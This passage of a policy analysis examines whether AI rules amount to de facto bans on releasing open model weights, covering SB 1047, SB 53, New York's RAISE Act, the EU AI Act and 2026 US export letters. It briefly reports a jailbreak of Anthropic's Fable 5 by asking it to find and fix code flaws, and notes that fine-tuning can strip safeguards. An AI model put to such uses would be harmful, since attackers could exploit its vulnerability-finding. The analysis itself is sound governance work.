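3. Is there another route to the same end? A hosted service is a good substitute for a customer who only wants answers from the model, but not for a hospital that needs to keep records on its own machines or a researcher who wants to alter the weights. Publishing a weaker model, or publishing through a foreign subsidiary, might serve some developers and not others.

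4. How long does the obstacle last? The relevant comparison is with how long the release stays valuable. Moonshot published Kimi K3's successor only 100 days after K3 itself, so a delay that a seed company could survive might outlast a model's entire time as the best one available.

5. Can those affected remove the obstacle by their own effort? A laboratory that fails a published test for a known reason can fix the fault and try again. The European seed companies had no such option, because more data from them would not have produced the new legislation that some governments were waiting for.

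The answers have to be considered together rather than added into a score. If nobody can comply, that settles the second question, and the obstacle is a ban unless it will soon end or another route serves the same end. If some can comply, the measure may still be a ban for an identifiable group, such as university laboratories, as the marijuana tax was for unregistered buyers. The third question is probably the easiest to get wrong, because officials and developers tend to describe "the same end" differently. An official may count a hosted service as access to the model, while a developer may think access means having a copy.

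### Whether intent matters

A measure can be a de facto ban without anyone intending it. The WTO panel relied on what European authorities had done, although they denied that a moratorium existed. Under the *Casey* test, a harmful effect was enough, even without a harmful purpose. In *Lucas*, the legislature's stated aim of protecting the coast did not excuse the state from paying. Intention did matter to a narrower question in *Leary*, where the Court used Congress's intention to decide whether a purchase by an unregistered buyer was legal under the Act, though its decision on that question did not make the purchase any safer.

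Intent does help predict what officials will do next. If open models cannot pass a safety test, officials who never meant to stop releases have a reason to revise it. Officials who wanted to stop them may replace the test with another obstacle once developers learn to pass it. Intent can also affect whether a court upholds a measure.

Whether a measure is a ban is also separate from whether it is justified. The WTO panel first found that a moratorium existed, then asked if there was a good reason for the delays. The majority in *Hellerstedt* combined the two questions by weighing burdens against benefits, which may be sensible for a court but makes the word "ban" less useful. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a rule that kept everyone from publishing it would be a ban and might well be justified.

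### Burdens, deterrents, delays and bans

Opponents of a regulation often call it a ban, and supporters often call it a formality. Four terms describe most of the cases in between.

A burden makes publishing more expensive or laborious, but most developers who wanted to publish still do. A deterrent leaves developers able to publish, but some choose not to, usually because they fear a penalty or the loss of customers. A delay postpones publication until a date or event that will actually arrive. A ban leaves those it affects no practical way to publish while publishing is still worthwhile.

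As with a licence requirement, the text of a restriction does not by itself determine whether it is a delay, a deterrent or a ban. A 30-day review is a delay if officials meet the deadline, but can become a ban if they repeatedly ask for more information. A fine that rarely applies is a weak deterrent, but it can stop nearly everyone from publishing if developers cannot tell when it will apply and the amount would bankrupt them. Deterrents are the hardest to classify because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer who was deterred from publishing from one who never wanted to publish.

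### A release decision with numbers

A simple model shows how approval, delay and cost combine. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a developer must pay for tests and paperwork, wait for a decision, and publish only if the decision is favourable. The release is worth attempting if

p × V × 2^(−d/h) > C

where p is the chance of approval, V is the value to the developer of releasing today, d is the delay, h is the time in which that value halves, and C is the cost of compliance. The term 2^(−d/h) is the fraction of the value left after the wait. If the value halves every four months, half remains after four months and a quarter after eight.

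Suppose a model's release is worth $20 million (V), the chance of passing the test is 0.5 (p), and the release loses half its value every four months (h). With no delay, the developer would pay at most $10 million to seek approval. A six-month delay leaves about 35% of the value, which lowers that limit to about $3.5 million. A one-month delay leaves 84%, for a limit of about $8.4 million. A cost of $5 million would therefore burden this developer if the procedure took one month but stop the release if it took six, even with the same test, fee and chance of passing.

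The formula also covers three of the mechanisms from the cases. If nobody can comply, p is zero, and the release is not worth attempting at any cost above zero. If officials never decide, d grows without limit and the remaining value shrinks towards zero, as it did for the seed companies. If C is high enough, it has the same effect as the tariff on bananas.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small developers. If compliance costs $1 million, with the same even chance of approval and the same six-month wait, only developers who value the release at more than about $5.7 million would go ahead. Cutting the wait to one month lowers that figure to about $2.4 million, so a regulator could let more small developers publish by deciding faster, without weakening the test.

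A small, vague legal risk can deter a release more effectively than a large fee. Suppose the developer also expects a 5% chance of a $100 million penalty if it publishes, an average loss of $5 million. After a six-month wait, the release is worth about $7.1 million, or $2.1 million after subtracting that loss. Multiplying by the 50% chance of approval lowers the limit from $3.5 million to about $1 million. If the chance of the penalty rises slightly above 7%, the limit reaches zero and the developer gives up even if compliance is free.

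If the delay is equally likely to be one month or eleven, its average is still six months, but the limit rises from $3.5 million to about $4.9 million. This is because, compared with a six-month wait, the quick decision preserves far more value than the slow one loses. The higher limit applies only to a developer who cares about average results. A start-up that would run out of money in the eleventh month might reasonably prefer a guaranteed six-month wait.

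V is the weakest input. A company that earns money from hosting may earn little directly from publishing the weights, and may benefit mainly by attracting engineers or setting a standard that others build on. Universities and state-backed laboratories may want to publish for reasons that have no market price. V also leaves out the release's benefits and possible harms to everyone else. The formula can therefore predict that a developer will give up, but a government would need a different calculation to decide whether that outcome is desirable.

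## Legal duties that a developer cannot perform after publishing weights

A law can leave the release of weights legal but impose a duty that only the operator of a hosted service can perform, such as shutting down every copy of a model. Opponents of California's SB 1047 said in 2024 that the bill did this. Often a word or two in a law, such as "controlled" or "unreleased", determines whether the duty continues after release.

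### Six duties, before and after release

Each of the duties below is easier to perform for a hosted model than for a downloaded one.

| Duty | Developer of a closed model | Developer who has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | Stops its own servers, which ends all authorised use | Stops its own hosted service, while downloaded copies keep running |
| Keep the weights secure | Guards them against outsiders and its own staff | Has nothing left to guard in the published version |
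| Monitor use | Screens and logs requests | Logs requests to its own service, and otherwise relies on public reports |
| Identify customers | Checks them when they open an account | Can ask for names on its own download page, but not from people who get a copy elsewhere |
| Correct faults | Changes the model for every user at once | Publishes a corrected version and a warning |
| Answer for modified versions | Supervises any fine-tuning it offers | Can test likely modifications before release, but cannot control them afterwards |

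A legislature can limit a shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, so that a developer of open weights complies if it can switch off its own servers. This removes the conflict with open release, but the duty then does nothing about downloaded copies, which are the ones that worry people who want it to apply to open models. The legislature could also require cloud companies to stop running a model on request, but anyone with suitable hardware could still run it themselves.

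A duty to keep weights secure can end when the developer publishes them, because anyone can then download them. Until then, security matters as much for an open model as for a closed one, because a thief who leaks the weights early takes away the developer's chance to finish testing or decide against release. The duty also has to apply to each version separately. Mistral gives selected partners access to a specialised variant of Large 4, according to *Mistral Large 4* on the Austrian site news.at, and a law could require Mistral to keep that variant secure.

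Whether a developer can perform a monitoring duty after publishing weights depends mainly on what triggers the duty. The developer can report incidents it discovers, but it cannot detect every incident. A workable duty would therefore require the developer to provide a way for people to report problems, and to pass on the serious reports.

Checking the identity of people who download a model works only until one of them reposts the files. If the developer also had to prevent reposting, it could share the weights only with approved recipients under contract, which is no longer open release. A duty to check identities makes more sense for companies that host the model or rent out the computers it runs on. A duty to correct faults can become, after release, a duty to publish a fix and warn users within a set time. It would be impossible to perform only if the developer had to make sure that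 everyone installed the fix.

Responsibility for modified versions is the hardest duty to redraft. If it ended at release, a developer would have no legal reason to care whether anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards from a dangerous model. But unlimited responsibility would make the developer answerable for everything strangers did to the model. A legislature can choose something in between, such as limiting responsibility to modifications that were foreseeable before release, or to harm to which the original model contributed materially. A developer can perform such a duty, but only by predicting what other people will do.

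### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it in September. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

An early version required the developer to keep the ability to shut the model down until it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety and for modifications after training. Opponents argued that the shutdown duty would end open release, because a developer cannot shut down a model on other people's computers. They would have been right about any version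 that required developers to stop copies they had given away. The safety determination was also harder to make for an open model, because the developer would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities that strangers might add.

The shutdown objection did not apply to the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, so a copy on someone else's computer would have been a derivative outside the developer's control. A developer that published its weights could therefore have complied by being able to stop its own training runs and servers.

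The duty to report incidents had the same limit. By July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) already described it as covering only derivatives "within the control of the developer" and requiring reports within 72 hours. The cybersecurity clause was less clear, because "controlled by the developer" might have applied only to derivatives and not to the original model. But downloaded copies were themselves derivatives, so the developer would probably not have had to protect them.

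The bill did not define "control". A developer controls copies on its own servers but not on a stranger's laptop. Other copies are harder to classify, such as those hosted by cloud companies under a licence that requires the developer's permission and lets the developer withdraw it. A court might have decided that the developer controlled those copies, and the developer would then have needed a way to make the hosts stop running them.

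Under another provision, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. This would have protected the original developer if another company substantially rebuilt its model. It would have been little help against misuse, because removing safeguards costs far less than $10 million.

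The legislature apparently meant the original developer to remain answerable for cheaper modifications, but the bill's final wording was defective. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $500 would have been neither a derivative nor a new covered model. A court might have corrected this, since the bill also required developers to describe how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

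Those risks were a more serious problem for open models than the shutdown duty. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct, and other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not make the model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Both rules also covered derivatives outside the developer's control, so a developer who wanted to publish weights would have had to judge in advance what people could do with the model after changing it.

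The bill made that judgement somewhat easier. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. A developer could therefore compare its model with textbooks and search engines, but not with a rival's open model above the threshold. Another provision may have disadvantaged open developers. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If most of those models were closed, their developers could point to monitoring and account checks that an open developer could not match.

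If a violation caused injury or damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which the bill did not cap. Some developers might have kept their weights closed because they could not predict how a court would treat harm caused by a model that a stranger had modified.

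Some duties had no clear end date. A developer had to submit a compliance statement every year, including an assessment of the harm that derivatives might cause, for as long as the model remained in public use. For a downloadable model, that might be long after the developer had stopped working on it. This duty was burdensome but possible to perform.

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called these "know your customer" requirements, after the checks that banks perform. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to record who the customer was, ask whether they intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down their resources. The smallest cluster the bill covered would need about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed to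 perform 10^26 operations. A customer who rented eight processors to run a downloaded model would have been far below that scale, so these checks would have done little to stop misuse of open weights.

The final bill was therefore a burden for most models above the threshold, and it might have deterred cautious developers, but it was not a de facto ban on open release. It also contained a de jure ban on releasing any covered model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk. It is uncertain how many open models this ban would have stopped, because the bill was vetoed and no court ever interpreted "unreasonable".

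### California's SB 53

California's next attempt, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has no shutdown duty and no prohibition on risky releases. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places extra duties on "large" ones, whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

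A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer uses cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from theft. The Act does not require the developer to guard weights after release, so this duty does not conflict with publishing them.

The Act also treats publishing weights as a normal way to make a model available. Its definition of "deploy" includes giving a third party a model for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so it covers both hosted services and downloads. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with details such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.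 All of this can go in the model card that developers commonly publish. No official has to approve the report, so the duty need not delay a release.

After release, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and unauthorised modification of weights that results in injury or death. It is unclear whether a version fine-tuned by someone else counts as one of the developer's "frontier models". But the developer has to report only the incidents it discovers, so it can comply by also reporting those that involve modified versions.

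Under SB 53, someone who fine-tunes an open model is a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and adapts it with little compute therefore has no duty to publish a transparency report. If its changes make the model dangerous, perhaps no one has a duty to assess the result.

A developer could still impose an impossible duty on itself through its own framework, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking it. If the framework promised to monitor all use of every model, the developer would break it by publishing weights. The developer can avoid this by limiting the promise to models it hosts. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act separately forbids materially false or misleading statements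 about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knew its safeguards were easy to remove should not claim that they were hard to remove.

SB 53 places little burden on open release. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford the paperwork, and the penalty clause does not apply to smaller developers.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York started with a stricter text. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). This would have raised the same question as SB 1047 about models that become dangerous after modification.

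The final version dropped that approach. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the 2025 text with requirements that closely follow California's, including the definition of "deploy" and the reference to "unreleased model weights". The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

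New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer of open weights can meet this deadline because the Act does not require it to discover every incident. The Act is therefore another burden, not a ban. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, and a rule that extended security or monitoring duties to published weights could change this conclusion.

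Illinois added an audit requirement in SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted law keeps the limit to unreleased weights, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes how the audit would work. Each year from 2028, a large developer would hire an independent third party to check whether it had substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency requirements. The auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result.

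That audit examines whether the developer followed its published procedures, including those for deciding when to release a model, and does not require each model to pass a safety test. The audit is annual, so the developer does not have to wait for an auditor before publishing a model. According to the government-technology supplier Carahsoft, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. SB 315 imposes the heaviest burden of the three state laws, but large developers still have a practical way to publish weights.

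Developers whose models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have no duties under the frontier provisions of any of these laws, so the laws neither ban nor burden the release of those models. The exemption covers some capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a model's training total should include the computing power that another model uses to generate its training data. The answer could decide whether a law covers an open model made by distillation, since its developer benefits from an expensive model without having trained one.

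### What a federal law could change

Federal law could displace these state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting system. Any shutdown or weight-security duties in a federal frontier bill would therefore need the same scrutiny.

A shutdown duty would be a de facto ban on every open release within its scope if it covered "all copies", but not if it covered only copies under the developer's control. Security duties are easier to misread. For example, a bill might require developers to "prevent unauthorised access" to model weights without mentioning release. A developer might argue that publishing the weights authorises everyone to access them. A regulator might reply that a duty to protect weights makes no sense if the developer can end it by giving them away. The developer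 could face a large penalty if it guessed wrong, so the ambiguity alone might deter publication. Limiting the duty to "unreleased" weights, as the three states did, would remove most of that doubt.

### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

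A model loses that exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, explains that the full obligations otherwise apply regardless of licensing. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

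Losing the exemption does not by itself bar a developer from publishing weights. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, addresses the cybersecurity duty for public weights by ending its security commitment when the developer makes the weights publicly available or securely deletes them. The code also exempts from this commitment a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The January 2025 American export rule had a similar provision.

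The Code also changes the monitoring duty. Özcan and colleagues report that it acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users who build on the model. This shifts the work to a time when the developer can still do it, and makes the decision to publish more demanding because later monitoring cannot make up for a weak safeguard.

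The Act's remaining problem is the European Commission's power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, because a provider of open weights could not fully carry out a recall. This power does not prevent release, since the Commission uses it in particular cases and it is not a condition that every provider must satisfy in advance. It could deter a provider that expected the Commission to demand a complete recall and punish it for failing. The Commission could reduce that fear by stating that a recall covers only copies the provider controls.

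The rules also affect European developers more than some foreign ones. The Act covers foreign providers that place models on the EU market, and CEPS notes that they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. But after Italy banned DeepSeek's app in early 2025, people could still download the model weights, including from Hugging Face. A company with offices and customers in Europe has more reason to comply than one whose weights reach Europe through third parties.

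CEPS proposes giving repositories such as Hugging Face legal obligations, because downloads pass through them. These obligations would be easier to enforce than a duty on an absent developer, but they could become something closer to a hosting ban. A repository that was liable for every dangerous model and could not test them all might remove large models whose developers had broken no law. A duty to take down specific files after an official finding would carry much less of that risk.

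On present evidence, the AI Act burdens the release of frontier open weights in Europe but is not a de facto ban. Its main duties either end at release or have a version that an open developer can perform. Separately, the rules for mandatory testing depend on whether a developer can show that a capable open model's risks are acceptable when people can remove its safeguards.

### What the release of Mistral Large 4 shows

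Mistral kept its promise to publish the weights of Large 4 by the end of October 2026. According to news.at, it offered a preview through its hosted service on 6 October and put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October. *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), from the German technology magazine t3n, also reports that the weights became available on Hugging Face after a three-week preview.

This is useful evidence because Mistral is based in Paris and cannot easily ignore EU law. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code of Practice in 2025. It was still able to publish its largest model more than a year after the general-purpose rules began to apply. The three weeks between preview and release were part of Mistral's announced plan, so they are not a sign of regulatory delay.

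How much the release proves depends on whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, and news.at could not find the answer in the company's documents. A rough calculation suggests that it could. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters at each step, so training would pass 10^25 operations after about 32 trillion tokens. Large models can train on that much text, but settling the question would require knowing Mistral's total.

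Training compute can also be estimated from the number of processors, which t3n puts at 3,800 Nvidia units for Mistral. If each sustained 10^15 operations per second, which is an assumption about recent hardware and not a reported figure, they would pass the European threshold in about a month and reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws in about ten months. Large 4 could therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not to California's frontier rules.

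Mistral's licence allows users to modify Large 4 and use it commercially, but they need a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. That restriction might disqualify the model from the EU's open-source exemption even if the model poses no systemic risk. If so, Mistral published the weights without the exemption, which would support the view that losing it does not prevent release.

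If Large 4 is above the systemic-risk threshold and Mistral has met its duties, the release shows that a developer can comply and still publish. If it is below the threshold, the release shows only that Europe's lighter rules allow open models. Publication does not prove compliance, since the Commission could investigate later. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests and acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. Mistral measured the refusal rate itself, and the rate does not show how the model behaves after someone has fine-tuned it to stop refusing.

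## Licence letters, voluntary review and pressure on users in the United States

US states set their rules for frontier models by statute. In 2026 the federal executive relied instead on an executive order, letters to individual companies, private requests and public threats. These measures are harder to classify than statutes, because officials have kept some of the wording secret and much of the effect comes from what companies expect officials to do next. No measure reported so far prohibits American developers from publishing weights.

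### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The order gives instructions to federal agencies and places no duty on developers.

Agencies had 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

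The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, not before it releases the model to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer that takes part could wait much longer than a month to launch publicly.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. "Publication" here presumably includes posting weights. But the clause only stops officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, and a later clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws.

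Just Security, a forum on law and national security, argued that the administration could not lawfully have used this order to create a licensing scheme, because the order invokes no statute that would support one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a statute the order does not mention.

### The letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June covered two closed Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg reporting in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic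 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

American citizens and permanent residents were still allowed to use both models. But Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone hours after the letter arrived. The letter was thus an explicit licence requirement for foreigners and, while it lasted, a de facto ban for Americans.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws.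 Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

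Commerce issued the letter quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two unprecedented claims in the letter: that an AI model is itself a controlled item, and that letting someone use it remotely is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

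On 26 June Commerce exempted Mythos 5 from the requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and those of Anthropic, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

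Nobody has reported a similar letter to a developer of open weights. Anthropic could in time have built identity checks or served only approved customers, but neither works for a public download, so the same requirement would block an open-weight developer from publishing for as long as it stood. Commerce's legal theory might also be stronger against open weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call a chatbot's reply a release of the technology behind it, since the user never sees the weights or the code, but accepts that giving someone the weights probably is one. The general exclusion for published information would help a developer only once the files were public, and no court has decided whether officials could use a letter to prevent publication.

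### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 26 June, the day Commerce first relaxed its controls on Anthropic, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI's announcement described the customers as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

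Accounts differ on how far officials chose these customers. OpenAI's statement shows only that the government knew who they were. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm RANE, says the federal government vetted them and that OpenAI acted under pressure. OpenAI did not want this way of deciding access to become "the long-term default".

No one has produced an order, letter or statute that required OpenAI to wait. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, so the restricted period lasted about 12 days.

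### The August framework

On 4 August officials showed the finished review framework to staff from leading AI companies but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release, not early versions.

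The framework leaves out open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described this as an exemption for American open models, while Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that Chinese ones were outside the tests too. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released".

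It is unclear from those words whether officials would expect to review a model that is closed at first and open later. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights, and Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 for three weeks. If an American developer followed the same plan and officials expected a review during the closed period, the developer might have to wait even though its finished release was exempt.

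The exemption also means that a developer with a dangerous model could avoid review by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away their main product for that reason, but the review still excludes releases that nobody can reverse. Dario Amodei had wanted the government to test open and closed models alike. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the reason for the exemption is political, since the administration seems to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than it fears Chinese competitors.

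The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open weights. The administration had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

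### Why commentators call voluntary review a licence

Critics on the left and right use the phrase "de facto licensing" or similar wording. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same case.

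The executive order neither requires developers to wait for permission nor sets a penalty, but the critics see both a permission requirement and a threat of punishment in what officials did. Commerce had just shown that it could take a product off the market without notice. When officials then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company could reasonably fear the same treatment if it refused, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised a safety concern afterwards.

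Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, considers the GPT-5.6 episode decisive because until then there was a serious possibility that the government was singling out Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. The episode showed that officials would also slow down a company with which they were on better terms.

Still, the argument rests on two cases within a month, both before the framework existed. OpenAI cooperated while the rules were being negotiated and called the arrangement short-term. In August, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, rejected regulation, saying that any formal regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished making it. There would be strong evidence that the programme is voluntary if a developer launched a covered model without review and suffered no reprisal, and strong evidence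 that it is not if a company that had declined review received a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know the programme's covered models, thresholds or trusted partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

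The secrecy affects developers unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large closed laboratories have seen the framework, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, which publishes open models, did attend, but a small laboratory has to rely on press accounts to work out whether its next model would be exempt. That uncertainty is a mild deterrent, and publishing the definition of a covered model would remove most of it.

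A later accord added auditing to review. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for independent board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the White House announced do not include government approval before release.

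### Sanctions, blacklisting and federal purchasing

A Chinese developer that wants nothing from the American government can ignore a voluntary review, so measures against Chinese open models apply mainly to the Americans who host, buy or use them. In July the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, but it has not announced a ban.

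Scott Bessent's threat of sanctions for illegal distillation has also not been carried out. Reuters reported in November that American officials had stopped short of punitive action against Chinese AI companies (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Straits Times). Sanctions can prohibit most business with a company, including payments, so they would affect an American firm that buys access to Moonshot's own service. Their effect is less clear for a firm that runs a free copy of Kimi on its own servers and never deals with Moonshot.

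The Commerce Department has also considered using the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. The list restricts what people send to a listed company, not what they download from it, although Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access to a company's models. Commerce listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company still publishes some of the strongest open models. A listing would probably discourage use more by making users cautious than through its legal terms. A bank's lawyers, for example, may not want to explain why the bank runs software from a blacklisted company.

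On 23 November, Commerce added seven companies to the list, all from Southeast Asia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they included Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. A week earlier, the department had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule does not affect existing open models, but it could slow the development of later ones.

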